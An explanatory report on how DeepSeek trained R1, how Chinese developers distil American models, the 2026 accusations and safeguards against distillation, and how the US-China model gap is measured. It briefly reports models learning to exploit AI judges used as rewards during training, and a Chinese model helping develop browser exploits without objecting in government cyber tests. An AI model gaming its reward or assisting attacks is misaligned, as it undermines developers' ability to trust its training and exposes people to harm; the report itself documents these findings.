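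OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It published graphs showing o1 became more accurate both with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier model. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning.

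OpenAI did not explain how it scored o1's attempts, which problems it used, how large the model was or how much compute the training took. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep its competitive advantage.

Rivals therefore knew that reinforcement learning could produce a large improvement, but they did not know which version of the method to use. They also knew what the resulting text looked like. Many researchers suspected that OpenAI graded every step of the reasoning or had the model search through a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek tried both and could not make either work well.

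### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek found that something simpler was enough. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without seeing any worked solutions written for the purpose. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had so far only learned to predict text, and repeated these steps:

1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, programming or logic that has a checkable answer.
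2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns credit for putting its reasoning between the right markers.
4. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group.
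5. Training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The fourth step uses a quantity called the group-relative advantage. If the 16 attempts earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the credit for format, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58.

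| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem, while on an easy problem it mostly discourages the occasional mistake. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so the problems have to suit its current ability.

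The usual method at the time, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. DeepSeek's method instead uses the average score of a group of attempts, which saves much memory and computation. To keep training stable, it limits how much a single update can gain by making an attempt more or less likely, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

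Guo and colleagues avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. A program that checks the final answer against a known solution is much harder to fool, but relying on one limits the method to problems with checkable answers. They say that nobody has yet found an equally reliable reward for tasks such as writing.

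R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It scored 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and submitted the most common answer. The first version of DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, gave the single-attempt score as 71.0%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not favor length. The model began to recheck its work, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues note that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, so some of its early attempts were good enough for further training to build on.

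### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unsuitable as a product because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises. The model first learned from a few thousand readable examples. It then went through reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, it learned from about 800,000 examples, including the best of its own reasoning and some general writing. In the fourth, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning again, on all kinds of tasks. It added AI judges of helpfulness only near the end of this stage because the model soon learned to exploit them.

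After the first stage of training, R1 scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it reached 79.8% by the end. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero 75.8%, so DeepSeek seems to have traded some ability for readability. According to DeepSeek, the full version of o1 scored 79.2% on AIME and 75.7% on the science questions, which put R1 level with o1 in mathematics and somewhat behind it in science.

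DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version. DeepSeek published the method and the weights. A week later Nvidia's shares suffered the largest one-day loss of value in American stock market history, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, after eight outside experts reviewed it. The new version contained much more about safety and put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000. That figure is based on a rental price of $2 an hour per chip and excludes salaries, most experiments, and the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported for training the base model.

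Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's at about ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. Most of R1's total went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the base model. Training a model to reason therefore took relatively little compute for a developer that already had a strong model.

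### Parallel invention or following a proof?

Moonshot AI released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. It scored 77.5% on AIME, and Moonshot had trained it in much the same way as R1. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and training compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used neither tree search nor a second model to predict the outcome. Neither company could have copied the other's paper, so this looks like parallel invention within China. The shared release date is less surprising, since Chinese companies often try to finish work before the Lunar New Year, which was nine days away.

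It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek also invented reasoning models in parallel with OpenAI. DeepSeek published the group-relative method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. In November, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, described how it trained models on problems with checkable answers. The main techniques were therefore public before R1. After R1's release, Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

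In January 2025, DeepSeek credited OpenAI's o1 as the first model to improve its answers through longer reasoning. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024, and so many releases within a few months suggest a common trigger. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 less independent.

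DeepSeek had a preview of R1 ready ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. R1-Zero's training took only about eight days on 512 chips, so a laboratory that already had a base model and a suitable method could run the experiment several times in ten weeks. The short gap therefore does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek started long before o1's preview. News reports had also described OpenAI's reasoning project that July, before the preview. Rivals in Mansfield's surveys likewise often heard of a new product before its launch.

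DeepSeek and Moonshot most likely worked out the method themselves after o1 had shown that it was worth the effort. Google and DeepMind had been in the same position after GPT-3. If so, OpenAI's secrecy could not have delayed rivals much, because the most useful thing they could learn was that o1 worked, and OpenAI had to reveal that to sell it.

### American use of Chinese methods and models

American researchers began copying R1 almost at once. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced R1-Zero's basic behaviour for under $30, in a small model that played a number game. In February 2025, the Allen Institute switched to DeepSeek's algorithm for its reinforcement learning. That spring, Nvidia used R1's answers to train its Nemotron reasoning models, which it had built on Meta's Llama. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's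 advances.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) also credits DeepSeek with popularizing the "mixture of experts" architecture, which saves compute by using only the most relevant part of the model for each token. The idea came from outside China, and the French company Mistral had already released such a model, but DeepSeek showed how well a very large one could work.

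American companies also built products directly on Chinese weights:

- **Microsoft** offered R1 to its cloud customers nine days after the release.
- **Perplexity**, a search start-up in San Francisco, published a version of R1 in February 2025 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.
- **Airbnb** uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service chatbot because it is cheap and good enough, according to Luong.
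- **Cursor**, a Californian maker of programming tools, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. After a user noticed signs of its origin, the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and done most of the training itself.

It is unclear how common this is. Luong cites a rough estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese base models. Casado has since explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups that use open models, which he put at 20–30% of the total. That would be 16–24% of the start-ups he comes across.

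Download figures cover more developers but show less about what they do with the models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on a Chinese model. A download may be a student's experiment or the start of a product with millions of users, and nobody can count the people who use a model on a company's private servers.

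Some models also combine work from both countries. DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's answers, starting some from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Llama. An American company that downloads a Llama-based version gets an American model that DeepSeek trained further.

This exchange does not necessarily help the side that is behind. Epoch AI points out that laboratories with a lot of compute can copy those with less, especially when the smaller laboratories publish everything. An American company that adopts one of DeepSeek's methods can apply it with ten times as many chips as DeepSeek.

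### Why Chinese firms publish weights

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that nobody else can run, while their Chinese competitors give theirs away for reasons that differ from company to company.

Alibaba sells cloud services, so if a business chooses Qwen because it is free, Alibaba can offer to run it, much as Google gave away Android and earned money from searches. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and work with partners who install their models for customers. Meinhardt and colleagues cite one count that found at least 72 local governments in China had put DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025. Luong argues that companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, which few people outside China had heard of, used free models to attract staff, investors and customers.

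Publishing their models also helps Chinese developers get around two problems that American developers do not have. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send their data to a server in China, but they can run a published Chinese model on their own machines. A developer short of chips can let other companies provide the computing. Chinese firms also give up less income by publishing than American ones would, because their home customers are used to paying little for software.

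DeepSeek releases its models openly partly out of conviction. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology changes this fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said a company's lasting advantage is what its staff have learned, and that engineers are proud when others build on their work.

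Once some companies release their models' weights, others find it hard to keep theirs closed. Baidu's Robin Li had been one of China's best-known defenders of closed models, but the company released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. US companies faced the same pressure. Days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

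The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI since its 2017 national plan, and several cities now fund it. Luong sees a national strategy to spread Chinese AI and depend less on foreign technology. Government support has helped, but it does not explain the most important release, which came from DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the company had succeeded with little or no direct state help, and that China's premier invited Liang to a meeting only after it had become well known.

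If companies that are behind publish their models mainly to win users, their licences should become more restrictive as the models improve. At first, licences became more permissive instead. Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5 in 2024, but it released Qwen3 in 2025 under a standard licence that allows almost any use, and DeepSeek did the same with R1. By 2026 there were signs that licences were tightening. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists company-specific licences for the largest models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, though Alibaba and Z.ai still offer smaller models under standard licences.

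## Training Chinese models on the answers of American ones

Nvidia trained its Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a technique called distillation. American laboratories and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission and on a far larger scale.

Distillation lets followers train their models directly on the answers of a leader's model, an advantage they did not have in earlier technologies. A rival that took an iPhone apart in 2007 could see how Apple had designed it, but still had to make every part of its own phone. A company that sells access to its language model, by contrast, also supplies competitors with material to train theirs.

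### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other one the student. The developer of the student takes four steps:

1. It collects prompts for the skill it wants to teach, such as mathematics problems with known solutions.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong, muddled or repetitive.
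4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.

For an answer of n tokens, the fourth step adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where pₖ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's k-th token after seeing the prompt and all the earlier tokens. A token that the student thought 20% likely adds 1.61 to the loss. Once the student thinks it 80% likely, it adds only 0.22.

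When Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the term "distillation" in 2015, they meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible output. Customers of a commercial model mostly see only the finished text, and Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on that text. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the number of answers grows, because the words in the answers are sampled from those same probabilities.

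Filtering can make the training material better than the teacher's usual answers. If the teacher solves a certain problem 40% of the time and the developer asks eight times, there is a 98% chance that at least one answer is right. A program can then find it by checking each answer against the known solution.

Ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on o1's answers to mathematics problems. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, selected about 5,000 answers in which o1 had reconsidered its own work, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to translate them into Chinese. The resulting training set had 10,750 examples in the two languages.

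The student improved outside mathematics too. Three experts scored its answers to 100 general questions, and its average rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. But its accuracy fell on two Chinese tests of factual knowledge, from 47.1% to 45.8% on one and from 69.1% to 62.7% on the other, partly because it sometimes wrote as if it were searching the web and made up the results.

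In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, the team's model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview, a difference too small to mean much. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) pointed out that the teacher was actually o1-mini, which had solved 21, so the student had not overtaken it.

### How much it helps

The best public measurements come from one Chinese company distilling into another's models. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on R1's answers, and Epoch AI collected the scores:

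| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth of R1's 671 billion total parameters. The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH, an easier test, but on the science questions it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

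DeepSeek also trained a 32B Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and without R1's answers, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME. For a small model, then, training on a stronger model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

Distillation also took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek used roughly 4,000 times as many to train R1's base model.

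Those savings apply only to the last stage of training, and only to the skills that the tests measure. Epoch AI estimated a "several-fold" saving for a model that is good at many things. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit. Another piece of evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from its full-sized ones. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model probably has several times fewer parameters.

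Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy. The first comparison measures training data and the second measures parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. The benefit varies greatly with the test. Distilling R1 into Qwen cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on the science questions. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on other tasks.

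The estimate still helps show how much distillation can do for a company that is short of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.AI and the Shanghai developer MiniMax combined. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI similarly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold but does not close it.

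### What the answers do not supply

The student model has to be capable already. The Shanghai team started from one of the best open-weight models available, and 4 billion tokens of answers are a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. A developer also needs chips to run the model for its customers, however it was trained.

Training on another model's answers also does not replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who says a model usually needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. A developer has to build the tasks for that practice, the programs that score them and the systems to run millions of attempts.

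A student model also learns little that its teacher model cannot do. Huang and colleagues warned that developers who rely on distillation may stop inventing methods and instead wait for the next teacher model. That wait could be long if the leading laboratories keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

Teacher models also refuse some requests, which may leave gaps in what a student model learns. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's 2026 model, on 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32.2% on developing attacks that exploit them, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, whose safeguards the institutes had switched off for the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced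 requests of this kind, so a student trained on Claude's public answers would have seen few examples. This explanation is plausible, but a weaker model would probably fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks however its developer had trained it.

The safeguards may not carry over to the student model. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without objecting. The Shanghai team's model, trained only on mathematics, became slightly less safe overall, and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92% to 86.5%.

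### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

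| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | programming, data analysis, operating tools and computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and using tools |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched individual employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The firms in Mansfield's survey needed about a year to learn in detail how a rival's new product worked.

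These figures suggest that distillation mattered much more to some companies than to others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as much as it takes to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used in one stage of R1's training. Claude's answers were therefore only a small part of DeepSeek's material, though it may have collected more from OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls against China.

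The American government took up the complaint in a White House memo in April. Its author, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, replied that he had shown no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about six weeks before the accusation, so its answers could have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

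On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

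The amounts do not show that. "Billions of tokens" across six companies could be much less than Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax alone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but notes that such figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

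China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in itself, as does the advisory, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* shows. The American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without the competitor's consent.

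### What Chinese documents show

Some Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in an article AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Besides the Shanghai study, the article describes a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a small model to organise such teams itself.

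Reuters found that Chinese companies now sell or use software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a company pays once for an American model to solve a hard problem and can then reuse the answer. Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly so that factories can run small, cheap models, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

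The review is good evidence that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry. It is weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the papers it describes are about smaller models, often trained on the answers of old ones. GPT-4o, for example, was almost two years old when the Meituan paper came out.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Epoch AI's estimate fits their view better. Distillation that cuts compute several-fold probably helps more than any single published technique, but developers with a tenth of the compute need other savings too. R1-Zero, for example, learned to reason without a teacher model's solutions.

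### Contract terms and theft

Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters. OpenAI's terms of use bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission. A customer that breaks these terms can lose its account and may owe damages, but suing a company in China that bought access through a reseller is difficult.

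It is harder to call the training theft of a trade secret, because the laboratory sends its answers to paying customers and American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering. The same law forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, so false accounts may be a bigger legal problem for the Chinese companies than the training itself. American officials were cautious when they met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, saying that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but promised nothing specific.

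The Ministry of Commerce also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron is one example, and Olmo 3 was trained partly on the answers of Qwen models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba had published those models under licences that permit this, so the comparison does not show a double standard. American researchers were already using American models this way in 2023, when Stanford University trained Alpaca and Microsoft trained Phi-1 on material generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

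The charge of hypocrisy is stronger when it concerns training data, because American developers trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking and now object when competitors train on those models' output. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit that authors had brought over pirated books.

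### New safeguards and the delay of GLM-5.5

Anthropic says it now looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some types of customers more strictly, and shares information with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. That is difficult because the clear, correct answers customers need are also useful for training. Safeguards can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a laboratory cannot prevent it entirely while selling access to its models to the public.

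Safeguards at one laboratory may also push companies to distill another laboratory's models instead. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. How well such safeguards work therefore depends on the least protected model that is still good enough to learn from.

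Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but had not done so by the 26th. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reported. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's previous releases.

The same person said Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that the American rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, could push the launch into 2027. On this account, the safeguards contributed to a delay of about a month, and the chip rule could cause a longer one. Moonshot's warning that its releases could take twice as long also concerned computing power.

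A month is a short delay for a company supposedly built around distillation, but Z.AI may still have been using answers it had collected earlier. In that case, the safeguards will hold it back more with each new generation of American models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, based on its existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.AI can still improve its models through its own engineering, though it may have used distilled answers for this model too.

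All of this rests on one anonymous source's account of one model, and very large training runs often finish late for ordinary technical reasons. The effects of the safeguards and the chip rule will also be harder to separate from now on, because a company that loses access to good answers needs more chips for reinforcement learning just as those chips become harder to rent. If companies with plenty of chips inside China also fall behind, the safeguards are the likelier cause, but if only companies that rent chips abroad fall behind, the chip rule is more likely.

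## How far apart the best American and Chinese models are

Estimates of how far the best Chinese language models trailed the best American ones in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. Testers disagree even about the same model, so much of that range comes from how they measure.

Epoch AI has the longest record of this gap. It combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

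### From months to points

Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, the best of which are mostly Chinese. In the first months of 2026, the open models trailed by an average of four months and eight points. If progress is steady, these averages imply that closed models gain two points a month.

That conversion is rough. Epoch AI likens the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace of about one point a month, eight points would equal eight months rather than four.

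Small differences in score can also change the lag a lot, because the best scores rise in jumps as new models come out. Z.AI's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9 on the index, eight months after GPT-5 reached 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.6. The first American model above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The extra 1.7 points cut the lag from eight months to five, although the margin of error on each score is several points.

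One remedy is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. A trend line is less sensitive to single releases, but slow to show a real change. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports both kinds of figure.

### How CAISI scores a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ. On CAISI's scale,

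p / (1 − p) = 10^((θ − δ)/400)

The left side is the odds of success, so an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks.

If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

odds for model 1 / odds for model 2 = 10^((θ₁ − θ₂)/400)

CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, a score of 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has even odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time.

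| Chance that DeepSeek V4 solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability is obvious on hard tasks and nearly invisible on easy ones. On a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics exam, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. (The formula describes single tasks. A whole test usually includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can, which pulls their averages together.)

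To convert V4's score into a lag, CAISI looked for the most similar American model. That was GPT-5, which came out about eight months before V4.

### One model, several lags

DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look much better. According to CAISI, V4 was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old, on the tests the company reported.

The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by a weighted average of test scores, which it calls the Intelligence Index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60. *How far behind is open-source AI*, by the programmer yaroslavvb, matched each open model with the first closed model to reach its score on this index. By this measure V4 was 2.2 months behind, roughly what DeepSeek's figures implied and about a quarter of the lag CAISI reported.

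Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but that it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 465* that this lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

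| Model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | about 2 months |
| | Intelligence Index, matched by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| | CAISI, all fields | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, matched by yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| | CAISI, hacking | about 4 months |
| | CAISI, all fields | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index, matched by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 months |
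| | Epoch AI's index, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era, and finds that the time has halved with every generation. Chinese developers likewise took much less time to match o1-preview than to match GPT-3. These times show how fast a new idea spreads, but not how far behind the followers are now, because the leader has usually improved on its first version by the time they match it.

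### Was Kimi K3 only weeks behind?

The claim that China had nearly caught up rests largely on the first results of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. In blind votes on Arena, K3 beat every leading American model at building the visible part of websites. In the general text ranking, it tied with OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol. It also outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier "just weeks ago", according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

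Moonshot published its own results for K3 on 35 tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tests were about images or about acting as an agent. The tests included little mathematics and nothing on hacking, biology or very long documents. Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

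K3 did even worse at hacking, scoring well below the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models managed this for about 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 for none.

The two institutes also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

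K3 was therefore close to the frontier at making web pages and well behind it at hacking. But Chinese models were improving quickly at hacking. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier by a different Chinese company, had reached only step 11.

### Why testers disagree

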